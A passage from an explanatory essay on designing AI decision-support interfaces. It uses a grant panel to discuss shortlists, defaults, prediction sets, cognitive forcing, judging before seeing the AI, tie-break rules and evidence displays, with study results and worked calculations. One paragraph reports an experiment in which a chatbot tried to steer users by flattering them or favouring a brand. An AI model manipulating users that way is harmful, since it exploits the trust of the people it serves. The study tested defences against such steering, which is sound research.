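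| Case | Chose an alternative when offered one | Chose an alternative when offered more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opioid for back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Surgery referral for hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |

Offering more than two alternatives made no clear difference. In the opioid case, the shares were 55.2% with two, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. This is evidence against random clicking, which would have raised the share from 67% with two alternatives to 80% with four. Each of these groups had only about 67 physicians, so the trial could have missed a modest difference.

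The trial used imaginary patients, and both cases concerned muscles and joints. It is still better evidence than the 1995 study, which had only one case and which a later study had already failed to replicate. A designer needn't worry much that adding a second good option will stop people from deciding.

The trial measured whether the researchers could steer physicians to the treatments the researchers preferred, but not whether the physicians weighed more reasons. The alternatives were all anti-inflammatories with similar risks and benefits, so a second one gave physicians little new medical reason to give up the opioid. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have mentally sorted the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else, and taken the larger group as a hint about what to prescribe. They cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which grouping the aggressive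 treatments on one line and listing the milder ones separately cut the choice of aggressive treatments by 11 percentage points. Someone who wanted to sell more of the aggressive treatments could presumably use grouping too.

If the AI shows the panel four youth sports projects and the library, sport looks like the normal thing to fund. A weak option can also make a similar but stronger one look better, which psychologists call the attraction effect. So the panel should count kinds of project as well as projects. Three football schemes and a library are closer to two options than four, and the screen could show the best football scheme beside the library, with the other two football schemes a click away.

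### Preselected choices

A default is what happens if people leave the settings alone. On the grant screen, for example, the boxes beside the AI's top three might already be ticked. Defaults save effort, which is a good reason to use one for a routine choice that nobody wants to discuss, such as the date on the award letters.

When the AI's choices for the awards are ticked by default, disagreeing with it takes more work than agreeing. If three boxes are already ticked, a member who wants to fund the library must first choose another applicant to untick, while a colleague who agrees with the AI doesn't have to choose anyone. If the boxes start empty, both do the same work. Members may also read the ticks as advice, as they do the top of a ranked list.

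The opioid case had a default too, because the prescription would go through unless the physician changed it. When the alert offered one alternative, 69.5% of physicians kept the opioid. The trial had no version without an existing plan, so its results can't separate physicians who kept the opioid because it was the default from those who thought it was right. The foundation's records of ticked boxes would be just as ambiguous.

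Starting with empty boxes means someone has to make the choice, but it won't make anyone read. A tired panel can still copy the AI's top three into the boxes in a few seconds. If the panel runs out of time, the safest default is to send no letters.

### When a shortlist beats the machine

Most panels will end up with a shortlist, where the AI chooses which applications to show and people choose among them. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models this arrangement mathematically to find when it does better than the person or the algorithm alone.

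Suppose members have one grant left to award, and the "best" of the 40 applications is the one they would choose if they read them all carefully. The AI's first choice is the best one 60% of the time, and its top three include the best one 85% of the time. One member reads those three. When the best one is among them, she picks it 75% of the time, so her chance of choosing it is 0.85 × 0.75, or about 64%. That is about four points better than taking the AI's first choice.

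Now suppose she sees the three options in ranked order, and anchoring pulls her towards the AI's mistakes. She finds the best option in only 65% of the cases where it is among the three. Her overall chance of finding it falls to 0.85 × 0.65, or about 55%, which is worse than the machine's 60% alone. To match the machine, she would have to find it in about 71% of those cases (0.60 / 0.85).

A longer list is more likely to include the best application, but it also makes that application harder to find. If the top ten included the best one 97% of the time and the person choosing found it in 60% of those cases, their chance of picking it would be 58%, again below the AI's. The right length depends on both figures, so a panel that has measured neither can only guess at it.

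In the model of Donahue and colleagues, the AI and the person each have their own ordering of the options, and each ordering is partly wrong. The probability of any particular ordering is proportional to

e^(−φ*d*),

where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. A higher φ makes badly scrambled orderings rarer. The AI shows its top few options, and the person picks whichever of them stands highest in her own ordering.

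Donahue and colleagues prove that if a person and an AI are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, they always do better together than either does alone when the AI shows the person exactly two options. With three options in total and φ = 1, each finds the best option 66.5% of the time alone, and together they find it 69.3% of the time. The proof pairs each case in which the person chooses the best option after the AI has ranked another first with a case in which she passes over the best option after the AI has ranked it first. There are equally many cases of each kind, but the first kind is more probable under these conditions, so the pair does better.

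The result reverses under complete anchoring, where the person treats the AI's ordering as the truth and adds her own errors to it. The pair then does worse than the AI alone, no matter how accurate she is or how many options she sees. In simulations with partial anchoring, the pair could still gain if the anchoring was weak or the list was short.

It also matters who is more accurate, because the person makes the final choice. With three options again, if the person has φ = 1.3 and the AI has φ = 1, together they find the best option 74.3% of the time, barely above the 74.2% she manages alone. If the AI is the one with φ = 1.3, the pair finds it only 71.4% of the time, almost three points below the AI alone. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Donahue (2023) adds that algorithms already outperform people in many places that use them, so gains of this sort will probably be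 very hard to get. That fits the experiments in which people working with a more accurate machine did worse than the machine alone.

The assumption that people and models make independent mistakes has some support. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of fine-tuned language models with a majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. The models judged 62.9% of the pitches correctly, and the experts' vote 41.6%. Both misjudged 22.5% of the pitches, close to the 21.7% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

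At least one of the two judged 77.5% of the pitches correctly, but only someone who always knew which to believe could match that accuracy. The model of independent mistakes also assumes that those experts judged before seeing any of the AI models' output, whereas a panel that reads a ranked shortlist judges afterward. Hiding the AI's order within the shortlist removes one source of anchoring and takes almost no effort.

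### Prediction sets

Unlike a fixed-length shortlist, a prediction set varies in length with the difficulty of the case. It contains every answer the model can't rule out at a chosen error rate, so it might hold one answer when the evidence is clear and four when it isn't.

Conformal prediction is the usual way to build a set of possible answers. It uses past cases to decide how plausible an answer must be to stay in the set. Suppose the foundation wants to predict whether a project will draw fewer than 25 people, 25 to 50, 51 to 100, or more than 100, and wants the set to include the true answer 90% of the time, which statisticians call 90% coverage. The foundation has 99 finished projects that the model didn't see in training.

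1. For each finished project, the model gives a probability to each of the four answers.
2. The foundation looks up the true answer and subtracts its probability from 1. If the model gave the true answer 0.7, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
4. It takes the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th. Suppose that score is 0.80.
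5. For a new project, it keeps every answer whose own score is 0.80 or less, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.15, 0.50, 0.28 and 0.07 to the four answers for the library's evening classes, the set contains "25 to 50" and "51 to 100". For a project where one answer gets 0.90, the set contains only that answer.

The method works because the new project is effectively drawn from the same pool as the old ones. Its score is therefore equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the old scores, and in 90 of those positions it is no higher than the 90th score. The method still works with a poor model, but the sets get longer.

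The guarantee describes how often the method succeeds over many cases, and the method may succeed less often for unusual ones. The guarantee is easy to misread as the probability that a particular set contains the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), for example, explains a set that names diseases B and D at 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them. With only 99 past cases, the real coverage could easily be 86% or 94%. The guarantee also lapses if new projects differ from old ones, for example after the bus route closes.

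Another problem is that the foundation knows the attendance only for projects it funded. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) deals with choices like this, where the outcome depends on the action taken. It checks coverage on real data from a randomised experiment. Because chance decided who got which treatment, the people who got a treatment could stand in for everyone. If a foundation picks its projects carefully, the funded ones can't stand in for the ones it rejected.

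How much a set of options helps depends on who is choosing from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers two extremes. If the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time (90% coverage), an expert who always recognises the right answer when she sees it will be right 90% of the time, however long the set is. Someone who guesses at random from a set of three will be right 30% of the time. Higher coverage helps the expert but may hurt the guesser, because it makes the sets longer.

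### The case for restricting choice

Once the machine has produced a set of options, the designer has to decide whether people may choose something outside it. The panel's agency seems to require allowing this, but there is experimental evidence that people do better when they are restricted to the set.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people identify what was in photographs and collected 194,407 answers. A strict version of the system required people to choose from the prediction set. A lenient version encouraged them to do so but let them give another answer. People were more accurate with the strict version. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez argue that the freedom to leave the set helps only people who can judge well when to leave it, and that most people can't judge this well enough. They compare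 the strict version to aircraft systems that stop a pilot from taking certain actions.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) later extended the idea to a series of choices. In its experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 squares and the player puts out one burning square at each step. An AI scored the burning squares, and the system greyed out those that fell further below the best score than a setting, ε, allowed. At ε = 0 the player could choose only the highest-scoring square, apart from a little deliberate randomness, and at ε = 1 the player could choose any burning square.

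With the best setting, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than players without help, on a measure that subtracts a point for each square that catches fire. They also did 2.3% better than the AI alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI, but the people added something, which is rare in experiments where the machine is stronger. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the result comes from one toy game. They also compared dozens of settings, so the best one will tend to look a little better than it is, though with several settings players did better than both unaided players and the AI alone.

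Restricting which options a person can choose can cause new errors even when it improves overall accuracy. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly without help. When she must choose from the system's set of diagnoses, she gets 80 right, but the set leaves out the true diagnosis for six patients she would have diagnosed correctly alone. The system therefore helps 16 patients and harms six, for a net gain of ten.

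Straitouri and colleagues show how to estimate this harm before anyone uses the system. The designer collects people's unaided answers and counts how often a person was right but the set would have excluded the correct answer. This relies on the assumption that a shorter set never makes someone miss a correct answer she would have found in a longer one. Nobody can verify this for an individual, but designers can test a weaker assumption about averages, which gives upper and lower limits on the harm. The designer can then set a maximum level of harm and accept only sets that stay below it. In their data, reducing harm also reduced accuracy.

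The case for restricting people's options is strong for questions of fact with a good record to check. It would be odd to reject it after accepting that the panel should usually leave attendance forecasts to a better forecaster, especially since a strict set leaves people some room to use what they know and a single forecast doesn't. The doctor's six patients are a reason to publish the harm figure along with the accuracy figure, and perhaps to let her ask a colleague for permission to go outside the set.

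The evidence doesn't carry over to the awards, because they have no correct answer to score against. The closest substitute is the application the panel would have chosen itself, so a strict set with 90% coverage would, by design, exclude the panel's own choice one time in ten.

Even for factual questions, the methods are ahead of their use. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that several experiments have found prediction sets useful to people, but that a gap remains between progress in the methods and practical impact. One early sign of practical value is a Google tool that gives clinicians a set of possible skin conditions. According to Straitouri and colleagues, a study by Jain and colleagues found that the tool improved the diagnosis in one of every eight to ten cases.

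Someone also has to decide how to act on a set that contains more than one answer. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the choice that minimizes the expected loss in the worst case the coverage guarantee allows. This cautious rule might turn down the library because the classes could draw only 25 people. A foundation that exists to try things might prefer to fund it in the hope that 100 people come.

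## Deciding who judges first

The panel member who would have scored the library 85 gave it 75 after seeing the AI's 70. If she had written down her 85 first, she would at least have noticed the AI's influence. A designer can change the order in which the person and the AI give their judgments without changing the AI, and there are four main orders to choose from.

| Order | What happens with the library's application | What can go wrong |
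| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine first | The member sees the AI's 70, reads the application and gives her score | Her score stays too close to 70 |
| Person first, then revision | She gives a score, sees the AI's 70 and may change her mind | She clings to a bad score or abandons a good one |
| Machine on request or after a delay | The AI's score stays hidden until she clicks a button or some time passes | She clicks at once, or waits without thinking |
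| Separate judgements | She and the AI score the application separately, and a rule combines the results | Nobody discusses the application |

Having the machine judge first saves the most work when the machine is right. The other orders take more effort, so they are worth using only if they lead to better decisions.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is a design step that interrupts quick acceptance. Medicine already used it to prevent hasty diagnoses, through checklists, compulsory pauses and a requirement to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice.

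In one experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two simple designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Three forcing designs delayed the suggestion. One had participants choose first and then let them revise their choice, another showed the suggestion only when they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

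When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. People without AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Over all the questions, forcing made no reliable difference to accuracy. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time with the simple designs and 57% with the forcing designs. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, these averages imply that forcing made people roughly five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that people relied less on correct suggestions with the forcing designs. If the same pattern held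 for an AI wrong only 10% of the time, forcing would lose more correct answers than it gained.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A foundation that asks its members which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one they do worst with when the AI is wrong.

Forcing may not help everyone equally either. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The full task required finding both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on this task rose from 2% to 11% with forcing among people with a high need for cognition. Among people with a low need for cognition, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient alone.

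### Waiting, asking and committing

Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences among their three forcing designs, so a designer can't use their experiment to choose among them. A delay is the easiest to build, but a member can check her email during it instead of thinking about the decision.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six obstacles on 24 people who were writing short texts with a chatbot. One required users to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. Another hid the reply after 15 seconds unless they unlocked it again, and a third blurred it unless they held down four keys at once. All six obstacles increased people's workload, the time they took and their feeling that the text was their own. Chen and Gero concluded that the extra effort helped when people spent it on writing but hindered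 them when they spent it on operating the interface. This is a reason to ask panel members for a provisional score instead of making them wait, although the study was small and didn't involve choosing among options.

A drawback of asking people for a first judgement is that they then stick to it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's estimates along with the image, while others made provisional diagnoses before seeing the estimates. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI's estimates differed from their diagnoses, they rarely revised them and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

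Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates first agreed with it more. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its estimates first made them only slightly more accurate because they also followed its mistakes. Judging first took no extra time, which surprised Fogliato and colleagues. Anchoring was minimal for findings that were critical or threatened the animal's life, so the order may matter least where experts are already most careful.

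A randomised experiment with trainee teachers gives judging first better support. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that the benefit came mainly when the AI's recommendation was wrong. Participants had to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and those who judged first were less likely to copy the AI's error in either. Choosing a reason as well as a plan may have given them something to compare with the AI's recommendation. A score alone gives a panel member much less to compare, so the foundation could also ask for a sentence of reasons.

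### When forcing adds nothing

Other recent trials are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into those decisions. The failure was most pronounced among people low in need for cognition, which fits the worry that forcing works best on people who would have thought hard anyway.

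Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The chatbot tried to steer their choices, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without any protection, people followed 71.7% of its steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't reliably different from either figure. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the writing may have had some effect, but there is no evidence that it helped.

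What people think about during a forcing step may matter more than how much it slows them down. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question in an experiment with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks. The AI first produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out what would happen if one of the plan's steps changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

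The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions worked no better and may have worked worse. People still thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide. On the grant screen, a question such as "What does this score assume about who will come to the evening classes?" seems more promising than a box that says "I have considered the AI's limitations". But Ghosh and colleagues tested the questions on plans for writing, so a panel would have to find out whether the assumptions question also works on scores.

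Hiding part of the machine's reasoning is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and another with 210 correcting spelling and grammar. People who got a partial explanation with the AI's suggestion were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that showing the complete solution worked even better. It makes little sense to show people only part of an answer they can easily check.

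### The heart-sound trial

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging first protects people when a previously reliable AI malfunctions. Of the 48 participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students, about 40% were doctors still practising under supervision and 23% were experienced doctors.

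Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal and could replay each recording freely. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers checked it. In the trial, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

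Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants still caught some of the AI's errors, since copying it would have given them zero in the last block. Those who judged first were about as accurate on the sounds in the last block as they had been at the start, but many then changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer.

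Judging first made no difference overall, but in the last block, people who judged first got 52% right, where guessing between the two possible answers would get 50%. Those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%.

This doesn't prove that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people, their scores varied widely, and the gap in the last block is less than twice its standard error. But Schlicker and colleagues had predicted a gap in the other direction and found no sign of one.

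Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said its reliability had dropped.

### Why a first judgement didn't protect them

Participants' trust in the AI fell during the trial, but their confidence in their own answers fell sooner, even though their unaided answers hadn't become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

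If so, they made a reasonable mistake. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. On those assumptions, the AI is right and she is wrong in 24% of cases (0.96 × 0.25), and she is right and the AI is wrong in 3% (0.04 × 0.75). When they disagree, the AI is therefore right 24 times out of 27, or 89% of the time, so she should defer to it.

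Now suppose the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50% without her knowing. Only the AI is right in 12.5% of cases, and only she is right in 37.5%, so when exactly one of them is right, she should trust herself three times out of four. Her first judgement is the same whether or not the AI's accuracy has dropped. To decide how much weight to give it, she needs to know how accurate the AI is now, which she can't learn by listening more carefully to one heart.

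First judgements can help reveal a failing AI if someone collects them. The doctor in the example would disagree with the AI in 27% of cases if it was 96% accurate, in 50% if it was right half the time, and in 75% if it was always wrong. Software can count disagreements without knowing who was right, and alert someone when the rate jumps. A person still has to investigate, because the cause might be harder cases or a tired doctor. The count is much more informative if people answer before they see the AI's answer. That seems a stronger reason to collect first judgements than the hope that each person will stand by her own. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to spot a failing system.

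The trial's design makes its results harder to apply to ordinary work. Participants all completed the four blocks in the same order, which may have affected the results, although their steady unaided accuracy suggests that they weren't simply getting tired. The AI also failed completely within 40 recordings, while a real fault might come and go or affect only some patients. Its accuracy fell to zero in the same block in which the sounds and displays stopped matching, so it's unclear which change produced the results there. Doctors at work would also have more distractions than the participants did, though they could examine the patient.

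### Separate judgements and a tie-break

If people can't tell when to follow an AI's answer, a designer can have them answer without seeing it. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points in each and 4.45 points overall, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

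Most of the improvement came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. When the AI contradicted people, they mostly kept their own answer, much like the veterinary radiologists. They accepted its advice only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but overruled it only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

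| Who was right at first | Cases | Correct in the end with AI advice | Correct in the end with a tie-break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the AI | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| Only the person | 13 | 10 | 6 |

When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

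Explaining the AI's advice didn't usually close the gap. Berger and colleagues also had data on 16 versions of AI advice with explanations or related information, and the rule beat 11 of them. It lost to three, all in a task where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so they were little use as tie-breakers.

The choice of tie-breaker therefore matters. For a person in the least accurate third, using the rule with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third was 17 points better than getting AI advice, but using it with a tie-breaker from the least accurate third was slightly worse than getting AI advice. An organisation with one excellent but very busy expert should have her judge only the cases where there is disagreement.

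### Working out the accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their errors are unrelated. The rule can then reach the right answer in three ways.

1. The first person and the AI are both right, with probability *pa*.
2. The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker is right, with probability *p*(1 − *a*)*p*.
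3. The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tie-breaker is right, with probability (1 − *p*)*ap*.

Adding these together gives

accuracy = *p*² + 2*ap*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a second person breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. The tie-breaker correctly sides with the first person in another 9.8% and with the AI in another 16.8%. The final decision is therefore right 82.6% of the time, 2.6 points more than the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), and each of these needs a tie-breaker.

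If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the rule's accuracy rises to 0.889, which is now about six points below the AI alone. The rule amounts to a majority vote among two people and a machine, so the two people can outvote a better judge. When they agree with each other, they are right with probability

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²),

or about 0.845 if *p* is 0.7. Once the AI is more accurate than that, letting them outvote it makes the results worse.

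The rule doesn't protect against a broken AI either. If the AI is always wrong, both people have to be right to overrule it, so accuracy falls from *p*, the accuracy of either person alone, to *p*² (from 70% to 49%, for example).

The assumption that errors are unrelated is also optimistic, because people and machines tend to make mistakes on the same cases. That would explain why the tie-breakers in the ten datasets overruled the AI's mistakes only 47% of the time. If the tie-breaker in the 80% example did no better than that, and nothing else changed, the rule's accuracy would drop from 82.6% to about 79.4%, slightly below the AI alone.

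### Independence without deliberation

Berger and colleagues simulated the hybrid confirmation tree using answers that people had already given without AI. They calculated what the rule would have produced from every possible pair of people. This gives a fair comparison of accuracy, but it can't show how people would behave when using the system. Someone who knows that an AI is checking her work, and that a colleague will settle any dispute, may take less care over her first answer. But a tie-breaker who knows that she sees only disputed cases may examine them more carefully.

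The rule keeps people's judgements independent, but it doesn't require them to deliberate. The first person can click "yes" in two seconds. She never learns why the AI's answer differed from hers, and the tie-breaker gets no input from either. In the example with accuracies of 70% and 80%, the first person and the AI are both wrong in 6% of cases, and those answers go through without anyone else checking them.

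For the foundation, the rule suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether an applicant is eligible. A member and the AI could each check the 46 applications, and a second member could settle the disagreements, which would number about 17 at a tie-break rate of 38%. Someone should also check a few applications that the member and the AI both rejected, because a badly written form could mislead both of them.

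Accuracy doesn't apply to the awards, so a voting rule can't improve it, but separate judgements still show the panel what to discuss. Each member could read the ten finalists' applications, which takes five hours, and give each one a score and a sentence of reasons before seeing the AI's scores. Keeping those first scores private also stops members from copying one another. The panel could then start its meeting with the applications where the members' scores differ most from the AI's. If the members gave the library 85 on average and the AI gave it 70, they can ask what lowered the AI's score and whether that matters to them.

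## Showing evidence and arguments instead of a verdict

When the panel asks what lowered the library's score, the AI can answer that the applicant has little experience of running classes. That may well be the reason for the score of 70, but a member still has to decide how much inexperience should count against a library. The explanation doesn't help her decide that, and only makes the score look more carefully considered.

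Designers often add explanations to help people spot bad recommendations, but the results have been disappointing. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite an experiment in which explanations with no useful content still raised trust, and another in which people who saw how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors.

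### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the ease of accepting it. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the advice. For example, an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer may take as much effort to follow as the passage itself.

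In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes but not in easy ones, because checking the explanation in a harder maze was much less work than solving it. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a right answer earned them more money.

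Explanations suit mazes unusually well, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. Some claims about a grant are similarly easy to check. If the AI reports that the budget on page 6 adds up to £11,400 instead of £12,000, a member can check it in half a minute. If it reports that the town already has enough adult education, checking could take her an afternoon, so she will probably believe or ignore the claim without checking it.

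Explanations also affect how people see the machine. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The AI was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce obvious errors. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

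People who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, the statistical model directly linked perceived transparency to less switching (−0.255). But it also linked transparency to more switching through greater trust in the AI's competence (+0.211) and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision (+0.217). Together, these effects amount to slightly more switching to wrong answers (+0.173).

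That is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is correlational. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, not how transparent people found them, and someone who already likes AI may both rate it as transparent and follow it. The correlation between receiving explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a group of 200.

### Agreement that looks like proof

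An interface can also show the separate assessments behind a recommendation. Mishra and colleagues tried this with 240 people, who judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, assessed each advert three times: from the photographs, from the written specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict. Some also saw the two separate assessments, some saw explanations, and some saw both.

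The overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars, and the researchers chose the adverts so that this figure was the same whether the two separate assessments agreed or disagreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the verdict was right, but people treated it as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed correct verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

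Explanations had a milder effect. People followed correct verdicts 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without, but explanations did not reliably change how often they caught wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 61.8% with the bare verdict to 66.9% with everything on the screen, mostly because people agreed more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were. They would have scored 75% if they had followed it every time.

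The figures for wrong verdicts come from only eight adverts of each kind, so their exact size is uncertain. In real systems, disagreement between the assessments may also predict errors, which it couldn't do in this study. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a foundation that finds it does should show the separate assessments only when they conflict, and tell people what the conflict means for reliability.

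It still makes sense to score need and track record separately, because they are different questions. The danger is in presenting two answers from one model to the same question as though one confirmed the other.

### Five ways to present the library

The alternatives to a verdict with reasons attached differ mainly in how much of the judgement they leave to the member. For the library, they might look like this:

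| Format | What the member sees |
| --- | --- |
| Recommendation with an explanation | 70 out of 100, because the library has little experience of running classes |
| Evidence for and against | The nearest evening classes are 14 miles away, and the library has never run any. There is no score |
| Opposing cases | One page arguing for the library and another arguing for the established charity |
| Feedback on her reasoning | Her own paragraph about the library, with comments on what it leaves out |
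| Point-by-point dialogue | Her ratings and the AI's for need, track record and budget, with a chat about the differences |

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes the second format, called evaluative AI. People explore the possible answers while the machine supplies evidence for and against each one. The machine needn't recommend any of them, whereas in the usual design it recommends an answer and then justifies it.

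One way to produce such evidence is to calculate its weight, which compares how often a fact turns up when a hypothesis is true with how often it turns up when the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact | hypothesis true) / P(fact | hypothesis false)].

Suppose the hypothesis is that more than 50 people will come to the evening classes. Among the foundation's past projects, 60% of those that drew more than 50 people had a partner school, compared with 20% of the others. The ratio is 3, so having a partner school counts in favour, with a weight of about 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. If 30% of the well-attended projects and 60% of the others took place in the evening, the ratio is 0.5 and the weight is −0.69, which counts against. If the two facts are otherwise unrelated, their weights add up to 0.41 in favour.

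Showing that 0.41 on the screen more or less amounts to a recommendation. Showing the two facts instead would leave the judgement open, letting the member combine them with what she knows about this library. She may combine them badly, so this format is better suited to deciding whether the classes deserve the money than to forecasting attendance.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested displays built on weights of evidence. People made more accurate decisions with them than with recommendations or with explanations alone, and they relied on the AI less. They also rejected correct advice slightly more often than people who got recommendations.

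*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an aviation study in which a system gathered relevant information and highlighted problems at nearby airports instead of naming one for a pilot to divert to. Pilots accepted this support better than recommendations and overrelied on it less. They decided faster when the system also gave recommendations.

### An experiment on the evidence threshold

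In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for an effect on people's evidence threshold, which is how much evidence they require before saying yes. Accuracy figures can miss such an effect because two people can make the same number of mistakes while one says yes too readily and the other says no too readily.

The 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present in each set. Some words were there to mislead them. If they thought the theme was present, they also had to pick out the words that belonged to it. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

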